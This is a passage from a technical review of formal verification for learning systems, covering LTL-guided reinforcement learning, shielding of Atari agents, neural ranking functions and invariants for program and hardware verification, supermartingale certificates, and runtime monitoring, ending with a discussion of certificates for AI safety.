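- The designer knows a lower bound on every transition probability that isn't zero. If nothing in the room with the buttons has a probability below 0.001, about 1,600 tries are enough.
- The designer knows which transitions are possible, or how long the environment takes to settle into a steady pattern.
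- The designer can limit how long runs are likely to last.

An algorithm can also report a provable bound on how far its policy is from the best one after a given amount of training, though in the worst case this bound is useless. A deadline is probably the most practical of these options. A lower bound on the probabilities is easy to give for a dice game, but for a robot in a busy building, rare events are the hardest to estimate and may matter most.

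### Continuous environments

A real robot's position and speed vary continuously, so no table can list all its states. LCRL can instead use neural networks, one for each automaton state. Hasanbeig and colleagues used this version to train simulated Mars rovers. But Manganaris, Giammarino and Qureshi concluded in *Automaton Constrained Q-Learning* (2025) that existing methods for LTL requirements perform poorly in complex, continuous environments. They blamed rewards that are too rare to learn from and crude ways of enforcing safety, such as ending an attempt when the agent does something unsafe.

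Their own method, ACQL, gives the agent the places it must reach next. If the agent ends up somewhere else, ACQL relabels the attempt as though the place it reached had been the target, so the agent can learn from failures. ACQL also learns safety separately from reward. It predicts how unsafe the worst future moment will be, rather than a total over all future moments, and rules out actions it expects to lead to a violation.

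Manganaris and colleagues compared ACQL on three simulated robots with reward machines, which use an automaton to assign rewards, and the Logical Options Framework (LOF), which trains a separate policy for each subgoal. The table gives the success rates for a four-legged robot after five million training steps, or five million per subgoal for LOF.

| Requirement | ACQL | LOF | Reward machines |
|---|---|---|---|
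| Visit goal 1, then goal 2 | 98.8% | 91.2% | 1.2% |
| Visit both goals in any order | 98.8% | 76.2% | 2.5% |
| Reach a goal, never enter the obstacle | 85.0% | 8.8% | 3.8% |
| Avoid the obstacle until goal 1, then visit goal 2 | 87.5% | 0% | 0% |
| Keep visiting both goals, never enter the obstacle | 77.5% | 0% | 0% |

ACQL's advantage is greatest on tasks that involve safety. For the last requirement, the researchers counted an attempt as a success if the robot completed at least one full loop and stayed out of the obstacle for 1,000 steps. Both of ACQL's main ideas were necessary. Without relabelling, its average success rate across the robots and the first four tasks fell from 91.5% to 12.9%. When the researchers replaced the prediction of the worst moment with a sum of costs, its success rate on the safety tasks fell from 75.4% to 4.6%. They also trained a policy for a robot arm in simulation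 and ran it successfully on a real arm in a storage cabinet.

The comparison did not include Hasanbeig's method, LCRL, so it is only indirect evidence about LCRL, although LCRL also relies on rewards for progress through an automaton. ACQL has no finite-sample guarantee either. Its convergence proof assumes a finite environment and unlimited training.

### Inferring the automaton and blocking unsafe actions

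LCRL requires someone to write the formula. *DeepSynth* (Hasanbeig, Jeppu and colleagues, 2019) removed that requirement by inferring an automaton from the agent's experience. The main test was the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*, in which the player has to get past ladders, a rope and a skull to fetch a key before opening a door. The player gets no reward until reaching the key, so an agent that explores at random rarely learns anything.

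DeepSynth records the order in which the character touches objects on the screen and searches for the smallest automaton that fits the record. The agent gets a small bonus for each object it has not yet touched in the current attempt, and DeepSynth extends the automaton when the agent discovers something new. The agent learned to open the door, while DQN, a standard algorithm that uses a neural network, never scored. The researchers report that DeepSynth needed about a hundredth as many training iterations as existing approaches.

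In 22 smaller tests, DeepSynth learned every task, while DQN ran out of time on all ten tasks whose automata had four or more states. The automaton that DeepSynth infers represents what the agent has found and helps it explore, whereas the one in LCRL represents what a designer requires.

A designer may also want to make an existing agent safer without retraining it. In *Shielding Atari Games with Bounded Prescience* (2021), Giacobbe, Hasanbeig, Kroening and Wijk wrote 43 safety requirements for Atari games, such as not letting a gun overheat, and checked leading agents against them from 30 starting points per game. Every agent violated 24 of the requirements, and only four held for all the agents.

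The researchers then added a shield, a program that checks each action before the agent takes it. The shield uses the game's emulator to look a few steps ahead and blocks any action that cannot lead to a safe sequence of that length. Looking five steps ahead was enough for both agents they tested to satisfy all the requirements that depend only on recent actions, with no further training. But the agent trained with DQN never met 26 of the 43 requirements, with or without the shield.

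Such a short search cannot catch mistakes whose consequences come much later. In the bowling game, for instance, a bad throw misses the pins hundreds of frames later. Searching further ahead soon takes too much computation, because 18 possible actions allow up to 1.9 million sequences of five steps and 3.6 trillion of ten. The shield also needs an exact copy of the environment, which is available for an emulated game but not for the physical world. The later *Approximate Shielding of Atari Agents for Safe Exploration* (2023) replaces the emulator with a model learned from experience and also learns to estimate dangers beyond the end of the search. Its predictions can be wrong, so the protection is only approximate.

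## Neural networks as proofs that a system is correct

In several later papers, Giacobbe and Kroening used a small neural network as the proof that another system is correct, usually a program, a circuit or a controlled machine. In work on testing or bounding neural networks, the network is instead the system being examined.

This can work because a proof may be hard to find but easy to check. Finding two whole numbers above 1 that multiply to 8,633 takes some searching, but anyone can confirm that 89 × 97 works, however the answer was reached. Giacobbe (2025) makes the same observation about proofs that a system is correct in *Neural certificates*. An unreliable learner can therefore propose a proof, and a constraint solver can check it. If training goes badly, the solver rejects the network and the researchers lose only some computing time.

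In *Neural Proofs for Sound Verification and Control of Complex Systems*, Abate (2025) splits a proof that a system meets a requirement into two parts. A proof rule lists conditions that would guarantee the system meets the requirement, and a certificate is a function that satisfies those conditions.

### Proving that a program stops

In *Neural Termination Analysis* (2021), Giacobbe, Kroening and Parsert began with the question of whether a program always finishes. Their certificate is a ranking function, which gives each program state a value that must keep falling and cannot fall forever. One of their examples is a loop that adds 1 to x while x is below y or below z, where all three are whole numbers.

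The value −x falls each time round the loop, but nothing stops it from falling forever. A function that works is

f = max(y − x, 0) + max(z − x, 0)

While the loop runs, at least one of the two terms is positive, and that term falls by 1. The other term also falls by 1 or stays at 0. The total cannot go below 0, so the loop must stop. If x, y and z start at 5, −3 and 10, f goes from 5 to 0 in five steps. The function is also a neural network with two ReLU units.

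To find such a function, their tool νTerm runs the program on random inputs and records the variables on each pass through the loop. It then trains a network, with a penalty wherever the output fails to fall by a set amount. The network's design keeps its output from going below zero. Finally, the solver Z3 searches for variable values, including ones that never came up in the runs, for which the output doesn't fall. If there are none, the program always stops.

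The researchers compared νTerm with three existing tools, allowing 60 seconds per problem. They used 110 problems from existing collections, leaving out programs with function calls or more than two nested loops, and wrote another 14 themselves. The νTerm figures are averages over five runs.

| Problems solved | νTerm | AProVE | Ultimate | DynamiTe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 110 from existing collections | 84.2 | 98 | 95 | 77 |
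| 14 written by the researchers | 13 | 3 | 1 | 7 |

νTerm was behind two of the three tools on the existing problems. Its lead on the other 14 is partly by design, because the researchers chose features that they expected the other tools to handle badly, such as "or" and multiplication in a loop's condition. One of these loops starts with a at 0 and adds 1 to it while 4a² is at most n. AProVE and Ultimate could not prove that it stops. The multiplication makes no difference to νTerm's learner, which only sees a going up by 1, and a network with a single neuron found the ranking function max(n − a + 1, 0).

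If νTerm finds no valid certificate, the program may still stop. The sampled runs may be too short or too few to learn from, or the network may be right but the solver can't confirm it. For example, suppose a loop increases i to 100 and sets j equal to i each time. Since i and j are always equal in the recorded runs, the network may learn 100 − j. This is correct, but the solver will reject it unless it also has the fact that i = j. When the researchers put up to ten conditions in one loop, training continued to scale well, but the solver's checks became the bottleneck.

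### Circuits that run forever

A chip isn't supposed to stop, so its requirements are often about what it must keep doing. *Neural Model Checking* (Giacobbe, Kroening and colleagues, 2024) uses ranking functions to prove LTL requirements for hardware designs. The method builds a Büchi automaton that accepts the runs that violate the requirement, and runs it in step with the circuit. A violating run would visit the automaton's accepting states infinitely often, so the requirement holds if every run visits them only finitely often.

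The network V gives a rank to each combination of a circuit state s and an automaton state q. For every possible step from (s, q) to (s′, q′), it must satisfy two conditions:

V(s, q) ≥ V(s′, q′)

V(s, q) > V(s′, q′) if q is an accepting state

The rank never rises, and it falls whenever the automaton leaves an accepting state. The circuit has finitely many states, so the rank can fall only finitely many times.

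Their example is a buffer that fills up to seven packets, empties and starts again. It must be full infinitely often and empty infinitely often. The automaton can guess at any moment that the buffer will never be full again. It then enters an accepting state, where it can stay only until the buffer is full. In that state, the rank is 14 just after the buffer has been full and falls by 1 each clock cycle. It reaches 1 when the buffer is full again, and the automaton has no further move because its guess was wrong. The rank counts down in a similar way after a guess that the buffer will never be empty again. Before any guess, the rank stays at 14, so guessing never raises the rank.

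To train the network, the researchers simulate the circuit and the automaton from random starting states and penalise every step that breaks a condition. The total penalty has to reach exactly zero. They then round the weights so that the solver can handle the network and the circuit in the same integer arithmetic, and use it to search for a step that breaks a condition. They add any such step to the training data and repeat the process. The solver only has to check single steps, but the resulting proof covers infinitely long runs.

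The researchers made the 194 tasks in the main experiment by varying the size of ten common designs, and gave each tool five hours per task. The neural method solved 180. A commercial tool, called X in the paper, solved 156, and two leading academic tools, nuXmv and ABC, solved 117 and 57. A second commercial tool solved none. The networks were tiny, with hidden layers of eight and five neurons, and only four tasks needed retraining after a failed check.

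The results varied with the design. Tool X solved all ten tasks based on a VGA display controller, but the neural method solved none because training got stuck before the penalty reached zero. The neural method also took minutes on a serial transmitter that the other tools handled in less than a second. Because there were only ten underlying designs, the totals depend heavily on which ones the researchers picked.

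### Confining the proof to reachable states

The conditions from 2024 apply to every state that the circuit's registers could represent, including states the circuit never enters. This rules out proofs of safety requirements, such as "never enter the unsafe state". After a violation, the automaton stays in an accepting state forever, so the rank there would have to fall forever, which is impossible. The proof therefore fails even if the circuit never causes a violation.

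In 2025 Giacobbe, Kroening and colleagues solved this in *Let a Neural Network Be Your Invariant* by adding an invariant, which is a set of states that contains every starting state and that no step leads out of. The invariant therefore contains every reachable state, and possibly others, so the ranking conditions only have to hold inside it.

For example, a counter might start at 0 and go up by 1 each clock cycle, returning to 0 after 63. The signal a is on while the count is below 60, and b is on when the count is 60. Signal a must stay on until b comes on, and b must eventually come on. In LTL, this requirement is a U b, where U stands for "until".

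The automaton for violations has three states, called "waiting", "arrived" and "failed". It moves from "waiting" to "arrived" when b turns on, or to "failed" if a turns off first. Both "failed" and "waiting" are accepting states, because waiting forever would also be a violation.

While the automaton is waiting, the rank is 61 minus the count, so it falls from 61 at the start to 1 at a count of 60. Then b is on, the automaton moves to "arrived", and the rank is 0 from then on. The invariant consists of "waiting" with a count of 60 or less and "arrived" with any count. It leaves out "failed", where no ranking is possible, and "waiting" with a count of 61, which would lead to "failed" but can never occur.

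A single network represents both parts of the proof. A state belongs to the invariant if its value is at most a certain threshold. Since the value never rises on a step that starts inside the invariant, no step can leave it.

The researchers also replaced gradient descent, the usual way of training networks, with a constraint solver that finds suitable weights directly. The program first tries a linear function for each automaton state and adds neurons only if that fails. Linear functions alone, without a neural network, were enough for 48% of the tasks, and the full method solved 87%.

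The new benchmark had 634 tasks based on eleven designs, again with five hours per task. Liveness requirements demand that something eventually happens.

| Requirement | Tasks | 2025 method | nuXmv | rIC3 | ABC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety only | 206 | 190 | 206 | 196 | 206 |
| Liveness only | 219 | 192 | 180 | 110 | 78 |
| Safety and liveness | 209 | 172 | 154 | 129 | 96 |

The neural method had no advantage on pure safety tasks. nuXmv and ABC solved all of them, while the neural method failed on 16, all from one design. Most of these tasks were easy, since every tool finished 80% of them in under a second.

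The method was most useful for requirements that combine safety and liveness. It was at least 100 times faster than the best other tool on 43% of these tasks, and on 18% it was the only one to finish in time. But the comparison left out tool X, the strongest rival in 2024. For one design, the 2025 method also solved none of the 16 liveness tasks, 15 of which the 2024 version had solved. Giacobbe and colleagues describe their designs as textbook-level and acknowledge that the results may not carry over to other workloads.

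### Systems that involve chance

An ordinary ranking function is too strict for a system whose behavior is partly random, so researchers use a supermartingale, a quantity whose average value after the next step is no higher than its current value.

*Runtime Monitoring of Supermartingale Certificates* (Giacobbe, Henzinger and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a robot that starts at distance 10 from its target and stops at distance 1 or less. Each step moves it 0.01 closer with probability 3/4, or 0.01 further away with probability 1/4. The distance sometimes rises, so it is not a ranking function. On average, though, it falls by 0.005 per step, and it cannot go below zero. This proves that the robot will reach its target with probability 1, after 1,800 steps on average.

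Supermartingales can also prove an upper limit on the chance of an accident. If a gambler with £1 plays only fair or unfavourable games and cannot go into debt, the chance of ever having £10 is at most 1 in 10. Otherwise the gambler's average holding would rise above £1. The same reasoning applies to a certificate that is never negative, is at most 1 wherever a system may start and is at least 10 in every unsafe state. If its value does not rise on average, the system will avoid the unsafe states with probability at least 90%.

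Physical systems move continuously, so a proof about a step-by-step simulation does not formally apply to them. *Neural Continuous-Time Supermartingale Certificates* (Neustroev, Giacobbe and Lukina, 2024) therefore replaces the average change per step with the average rate of change at each instant. The certificates give a minimum probability that a system will reach a target region without entering an unsafe one, and a minimum probability that it will then stay there.

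They tested the method on two systems. In one, a neural network balanced a pendulum upright while random noise disturbed it, and a second network served as the proof that the control worked. The other was a random process common in financial mathematics. Each check took 15 to 21 seconds on average.

Both systems had only two variables. The checking program divides each variable's range into intervals, which cuts the state space into boxes, and calculates bounds on the certificate in each box. It has to split any box that fails the check into smaller ones. Each extra variable multiplies the number of boxes, just as each extra input multiplied the work in Ruan and colleagues' method.

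### Which requirements have certificates

A search for a certificate can fail because the search was too weak or because there was no certificate to find. Abate and Ichtchenko (2026), with colleagues at Birmingham, addressed the second possibility. In their example, a casino gives a gambler $1, and the gambler then bets $1 on each toss of a coin. A gambler who runs out of money can borrow without limit. The coin is fair unless the gambler is in debt, when it is biased against them. The casino wants to know whether the gambler will end up in debt forever.

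The answer is yes, with probability 1. While the gambler is solvent, he tosses a fair coin, so he is certain to fall into debt eventually. If his chance of winning a toss in debt is 45%, then once he owes $1 he has about an 18% chance of never being solvent again. Each time he becomes solvent, he later falls back into debt and faces the same risk, so the returns to solvency must eventually end.

An earlier kind of certificate, the Streett supermartingale, cannot prove this because it exists only if the expected number of solvent steps is finite. With a fair coin, the expected number of steps before the gambler goes into debt is infinite. Abate and Ichtchenko split the problem into proving that the process is certain to enter certain regions and proving that it stays there. They showed that suitable certificates always exist for LTL requirements that hold with probability 1, provided the states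 can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, even if there are infinitely many. For requirements that hold with a lower probability, certificates can establish a probability as close to the true one as the user wants. The theorem does not give a way to find these certificates, so a failed search does not show that the requirement is violated.

Reinforcement learning may offer one way to find certificates. An agent's value function estimates the future reward from each state. Abate, Contro, Giacobbe and colleagues proved in *Value Functions as Supermartingale Certificates* (2026) that, with suitable rewards, this function can be turned into a Streett supermartingale.

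Suppose an agent earns a reward of 1 for every step it spends in a target region, which it never leaves once inside, and rewards are discounted by a factor of 0.9 per step. The value is 10 in the region, 9 one step away and 8.1 two steps away. Subtracting these values from 10 gives 0, 1 and 1.9, so the difference falls as the agent approaches the region.

This could fill a gap in methods such as LCRL, whose main theorem is about the best possible policy. A certificate would apply to the policy the agent learned, even if a better one exists. However, the policy must meet the requirement with probability 1, and the average time it takes to make progress must have a limit.

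Abate and colleagues tested eight requirements on a 20-by-20 grid where moves sometimes went sideways. For each requirement, they tried one policy that met it and one that did not. The certificates were valid for all eight policies that met their requirements and for none of the others. But they calculated the value functions exactly from a full model of the grid. A neural network trained from experience only approximates the value function, and they left that case to future work.

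### When the model is wrong

All these proofs are about a model of the system. Suppose the model leaves out a hill on the robot's path to its target, and at the steepest point the chance of slipping back is 35% instead of 25%. The distance to the target then falls by only 0.003 per step on average, not the 0.005 that the certificate requires, so the proof no longer applies even though the robot is still making progress.

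The runtime monitor that Giacobbe, Henzinger and colleagues developed checks for this while the system is running. The model allows for some slips, so one slip is weak evidence, and the monitor adds up the evidence by placing imaginary bets. It starts with a wealth of 1. With one possible stake, each slip multiplies its wealth by 1.3 and each forward step by 0.9. If the chance of a slip is 25%, these bets are fair and the wealth does not grow on average. If slips are more common, it tends to grow.

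The monitor raises an alarm when its wealth reaches 20. While the certificate's condition holds, the chance of an alarm is at most 5%, however long the robot runs, by the same reasoning as for the gambler with £1. The user can choose a different limit. Giacobbe and colleagues report that the monitor detected violations effectively on existing benchmarks, but they guarantee only the rate of false alarms, so the absence of an alarm doesn't show that the model is right.

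### Giacobbe's case for certificates in AI safety

On Manifund, Giacobbe's organisation Zeroth Research describes a future in which AI systems produce formal proofs that they will probably comply with a safety specification. It names power grids, supply chains, robots and aircraft electronics as possible uses. Neustroev and colleagues point out that people often cannot make sense of a neural network's internals. A program could still check the proof, so users and regulators could rely on the result without understanding how the AI system works.

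They would also have to trust the specification and the model. "Do not exceed this voltage" is easy to write as a formula, but "do not deceive the user" is not. Engineers have tested the equations for power grids for decades, but no comparable model describes how people will respond to a chatbot. The approach therefore suits AI that controls physical equipment much better than it suits general-purpose assistants.

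According to the appeal, the biggest challenge is the curse of dimensionality, the rapid growth in computation as a system gains variables, but preliminary results in areas from automatic control to hardware design already show the potential of certificates. When a commenter asked which papers this referred to, Giacobbe named *Neural Model Checking* and the continuous-time paper.

The hardware results are the better evidence, because the solver can check huge numbers of states without listing them. The continuous-time results do not solve the problem of scale. A robot arm with six joints has at least 12 variables, an angle and a speed for each joint, and dividing the range of each variable into 100 intervals would give 10²⁴ boxes. The appeal presents success on larger systems as a hypothesis that the project will test.
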